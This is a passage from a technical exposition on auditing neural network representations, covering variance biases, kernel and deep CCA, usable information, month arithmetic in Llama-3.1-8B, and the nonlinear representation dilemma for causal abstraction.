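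The evidence for the hypothesis also has a selection problem, because researchers who search with linear tools will mostly find linear features. Engels and colleagues looked for features with more than one dimension and found few they could interpret. They say they can't tell whether such features are rare or their search was too weak to find them.

### Variance is a poor guide to importance

Even among properties that a linear method can recover, some explain much more of the variance in a representation than others. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*, describe a small network trained to classify the same inputs in two ways. The easy classification depended on a linear function of the input, and the hard one on a highly nonlinear function. The network got both right on all held-out inputs. In the last layer before the output, the easy feature explained more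 than 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%, although each determined one of the two outputs.

Easy features take up more of the representation than hard ones, partly because networks learn them earlier. Training the network on the hard feature first narrowed this gap. Hard features also allow several solutions that are not linear transformations of each other, which spreads their variance over more directions.

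This affects comparisons between networks. The network that had learned both features scored, under representational similarity analysis, as very similar to one trained only on the easy feature and very different from one trained only on the hard feature. Networks trained only on several hard tasks scored as less similar to each other than to networks trained on easy tasks with the same inputs. An auditor who relied on these scores could conclude that two models compute the same thing when they share only the easy part.

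Plain CCA avoids much of this bias because it ignores how much variance each direction has. The output layer in this experiment is linear, so both features must be linearly available just before it, and both should score highly with CCA if the table has columns for them and the sample is large. However, SVCCA might discard the hard feature, and CKA would count the easy one far more heavily, as would projection weights computed from the embedding. Similarly, the share of embedding variance that a table explains, such as the 46% in the British satellite audit, may have little to do with how much the columns matter to the model's output.

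Lampinen and colleagues cite homomorphic encryption, a technique for computing on encrypted data without decrypting it, as an extreme case. A system that uses it can calculate reliably even though the patterns in its internal states look unrelated to the quantities involved.

### Allowing nonlinear maps

Kernel CCA gives the analysis more functions to choose from. It replaces each embedding $x$ with a longer list of features $\phi(x)$, such as all squares and products of its coordinates, and runs CCA on those. In the product example, $x_1x_2$ is one of the features and the canonical correlation is 1. The auditor never has to write the list out, because the calculation needs only the similarity $k(x_i,x_j)=\phi(x_i)\cdot\phi(x_j)$ between each pair of inputs. With these similarities in matrices $K_X$ and $K_Y$, after centring, kernel CCA maximises

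$$\frac{\alpha^\top K_XK_Y\,\beta}{\sqrt{\alpha^\top(K_X^2+\kappa K_X)\,\alpha}\;\sqrt{\beta^\top(K_Y^2+\kappa K_Y)\,\beta}},$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have one weight per input and $\kappa$ penalises complicated functions.

The penalty is essential because an embedding with 768 coordinates has 295,296 squares and products. Without it, an analysis of 1,000 documents would match any table perfectly, and reducing the chance $R^2$ for a single random column to 1% would take about 30 million documents. The weights are also hard to interpret because each belongs to a document rather than to an embedding coordinate.

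Deep CCA trains two neural networks, $f$ for the embedding and $g$ for the table, to make the canonical correlations between their outputs as large as possible:

$$\max_{f,\,g}\ \sum_i\rho_i\bigl(f(X),g(Y)\bigr).$$

Deep CCA handles large samples better than kernel CCA, whose matrices grow with the square of the number of inputs. But the auditor has to choose the size of the networks, and applying the network $g$ to the table removes the weights on named columns, which are the main convenience of an audit. Keeping the table linear and using a nonlinear $f$ only on the model's representations preserves those weights. With one column, this amounts to training a nonlinear probe.

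A deeper problem with all these methods is that a sufficiently flexible map can compute the property itself. A large network can learn to detect pneumonia from the raw pixels of an X-ray, but that doesn't mean the pixels represent pneumonia in any useful sense. In the product example, it is unclear whether the embedding encodes $y$ or the kernel did the multiplication. The auditor can apply the same probe to the raw input. If it does as well there, the result can't be credited to the layer's representation.

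An unlimited probe would also make comparing layers pointless. As long as every input produces a different representation, no information is lost, so every layer gets the same score as the raw input.

Researchers have proposed several ways to account for a probe's flexibility. Some subtract the probe's score on a control task with random labels, some plot accuracy against complexity, and some measure how concisely the probe and its errors together describe the labels. Sutter and colleagues review these proposals and conclude that the debate was never resolved.

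### Usable information

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a definition in 2020 that makes the choice of probe explicit. Let $\mathcal V$ be the set of predictors that someone is able to use. The remaining uncertainty about $Y$ is the loss of the best predictor in that set, and usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that comes from seeing $X$:

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log f(Y\mid X)\bigr],\qquad I_{\mathcal V}(X\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid X).$$

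Here $f(Y\mid X)$ is the probability the predictor assigns to the true value, and $\varnothing$ means the predictor receives no input. If $\mathcal V$ contains every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information.

In the product example, mutual information is 1 bit. Usable information is 0 bits for someone limited to linear classifiers and 1 bit for someone who can also multiply coordinates. If the next layer outputs the product $x_1x_2$, the information usable by a linear classifier rises from 0 to 1 bit. Processing can therefore create usable information, although it can never create mutual information. A rise in a layer-by-layer curve represents an increase in usable information.

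The definition also covers earlier results in this audit toolkit. If the predictors are normal distributions with a linear mean and a fixed variance of ½, usable information (in natural-log units) equals $R^2$ times the variance of $Y$. The theorem behind LEACE describes embeddings that give linear classifiers no usable information about the classes. "This embedding no longer contains sex" then becomes "linear classifiers can't extract sex from this embedding", which is a weaker claim and easier to defend.

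The definition leaves the choice of $\mathcal V$ to the auditor, who has to justify it by asking who would be extracting the information. A company that sells embeddings should assume that a buyer can train a large network on them. An auditor who wants to know what the model's next layer could pick up has a reason to use predictors that are linear or close to it.

### A circle that the model does not rotate

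Months are a clear example of the second error, which is to read a positive result as an explanation of how the model computes its answer. Llama-3.1-8B represents months on a circle. An auditor who found canonical correlations near 1 with cosine and sine columns might suppose that the model works out "six months after August" by rotating halfway around the circle. Small networks trained only on this kind of wrap-around arithmetic do use circular representations to compute their answers.

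Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B instead adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same mechanism as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February. They used distributed alignment search to locate these quantities in the model's representations. The method learns a small subspace of a representation and swaps the part inside it between two prompts. If this changes the answer in the same way that swapping a particular quantity would, the subspace carries that quantity.

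The evidence comes from several directions:

- The model combined the month and the number of months at layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. The researchers could not reliably find a circle there until layers 22 to 25.
- When they moved the result for "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model tended to output 14, or sometimes 114. This kind of swap gave the predicted sum in over 60% of cases and never gave a month.
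- When they moved the result of 6 + 8 into a question about months, the model output February. For months, such swaps worked about as often as the model answers correctly by itself.
- A group of 28 units in layer 18 took part in sums of numbers, months, weekdays and hours. They tracked each sum with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, and not 12 or 7.

The researchers had to strengthen the signal tenfold to steer the answers along these periodic directions, and they acknowledge that the directions may not fully override the rest of the computation. The swaps are better evidence, and they are hard to explain if the model simply rotates a circle of months.

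This is consistent with the results of Engels and colleagues, whose interventions changed the representation of the input day or month. Later layers can use the circle to identify August and then do the arithmetic in another form. But it does mean that a successful intervention on a structure shows only that the model uses information from it, not how it uses that information.

A representation can also contain structure that the model doesn't use for the task. GPT-2 has circles for weekdays and months, yet it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions and 10 of 144 month questions correctly, about as many as it would have by guessing. A layer can also contain structure that it merely copied from its input. In a Transformer, each layer adds its result to its input, so a layer that contributes nothing still passes on whatever was linearly recoverable before. An audit would give that layer a high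 score for a property it didn't help compute. An untrained layer can score highly too, as the comparisons with random networks showed.

### The non-linear representation dilemma

Interventions may not settle what a model computes, even though changing a property that is merely recoverable shouldn't change the output. Researchers have built a general theory on this idea, in which an algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network if some map links the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a state has the same effect as changing the matching variable. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) explains that distributed alignment search looks for these variables in linear subspaces.

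Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if the map can be nonlinear, which the definition allows. They prove that almost any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of almost any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs can be listed, as texts and digital images can.
2. Every input produces a different internal state at each layer.
3. At each layer, some internal state leads to every possible output.
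4. The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps.
5. The network solves the task.

The second assumption implies that an internal state identifies its input, so the map can assign to that state whatever values the algorithm's variables would have. The third implies that some state always produces the answer the algorithm would give after a change, and the map can select that state. The map therefore performs the algorithm's computation itself, so a perfect match doesn't show how the network solves the task.

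Their experiments show that training can find such maps in practice, even when the last assumption fails. In one task, models had to complete sentences such as "Kristi gave it to" after text that introduced Juana and Kristi. The algorithm's one internal variable recorded the order of the names. For language models with random weights, a trained nonlinear map matched this algorithm perfectly, although the models couldn't do the task. In a small network that compares pairs of vectors, maps of this kind exceeded 80% before the network had any training.

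Linear maps gave more plausible results. In the largest language model tested, the linear map's success rose during training roughly in line with the model's own accuracy, and was nearly perfect only at the end. Sutter and colleagues say that this inclines them towards the linear hypothesis, but that they can't justify it formally. The linear map sometimes scored higher than the model itself, so it too may have learned part of the task.

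A linear map can miss information that the model stores nonlinearly, while an unrestricted map can find any algorithm in any model, and no accepted principle determines how complex a map should be between these extremes. "The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma" gives this problem its name. It recommends linear maps where there is reason to believe that the relevant features are linear, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

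Two of their results suggest how an auditor could make that trade-off less arbitrary. The nonlinear map's accuracy was low when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new names exposes a map that has only memorised the old ones. As training progressed, increasingly simple maps were enough for a perfect match. An auditor can therefore fit maps of increasing complexity to both the trained model and an untrained copy. If only the trained model allows a simple map, training has changed how the model arranges the information. If both need a complex map, the match probably comes from the map rather than from anything the model learned.
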